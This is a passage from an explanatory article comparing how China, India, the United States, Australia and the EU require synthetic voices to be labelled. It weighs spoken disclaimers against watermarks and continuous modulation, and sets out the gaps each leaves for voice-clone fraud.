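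The labelling measures that took effect alongside the standard leave another gap, because a user can ask for a file without the audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months, which helps investigators trace a fake but doesn't warn the person who hears it.

It is unclear how consistently Chinese services add the labels. An outsider could check without any company's detector by generating speech with each service and listening for the labels.

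### India, the United States and Australia

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require an audible disclosure before synthetic audio. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover the first 10% of a recording, or six minutes of an hour-long podcast, but the final rules dropped that figure. As far as feasible, the audio must also carry permanent metadata or another technical record of its origin.

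In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use them. The ruling doesn't require a mark on the voice. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated audio, images and video, and to offer users the option of a perceptible one, which scammers are unlikely to choose. Lawmakers postponed the act's start to August 2026.

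Australia's revised commercial radio code is narrower. Stations must tell listeners when a synthetic voice presents a regular programme or news bulletin, according to Telecompaper's *Australian commercial radio code introduces AI disclosure requirements*. Spoken labels suit radio because a station controls its broadcast and has little reason to hide the announcement.

### Why not modulate the whole voice?

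Bontcheva and colleagues do not explain why they chose inserted labels over continuous modulation, and their code does not mention modulation, but the surrounding rules suggest some reasons. Anyone who knows the language can understand a spoken label, whereas people have to learn what a flutter means. Under the AI Act, labels on artistic and satirical works must not hamper people's enjoyment of them, and a buzz throughout a radio play probably would. The Commission also warns in its guidelines that people stop noticing notices they see too often, though that may apply less to modulation if Arnal and Gonçalves are right that people don't get used to rough sounds.

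The code may permit modulation. As an alternative to the spoken disclaimer, it allows "other forms of audible disclosures" and gives an earcon only as an example. A broadcaster that runs a campaign to teach people what a 30 Hz flutter means could therefore argue that the flutter qualifies. It would still have to show that listeners recognise the mark immediately and without sustained attention, which nobody has tested. The task force could test this before it chooses a common sound, by comparing a spoken disclaimer, the Chinese rhythm and a modulated voice.

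The EU's choice leaves gaps in cases like the sister's voice message. The duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to a private individual who cloned the man's voice for purely personal reasons, even if that person posts the clip on social media. Someone who regularly makes money from such messages counts as a professional and would have to announce that the voice is fake, but a fraudster won't do that. A messaging company that only transmits the clip isn't responsible, though the Commission encourages such companies to preserve marks and help people detect them. The sister would therefore hear no warning, and her protection would depend on the provider's watermark and on her checking for it.

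Open-source software also weakens that protection. Article 50 covers complete speech generators, even free and open-source ones, but not a model or software component released separately for others to build on.

Under the Chinese rules, the same message would normally contain a label she could hear without a detector, unless its maker had requested an unlabelled file or cut the label out. If the rules required modulation instead, cutting the clip wouldn't remove the mark, but the sender could still reverse the modulation.
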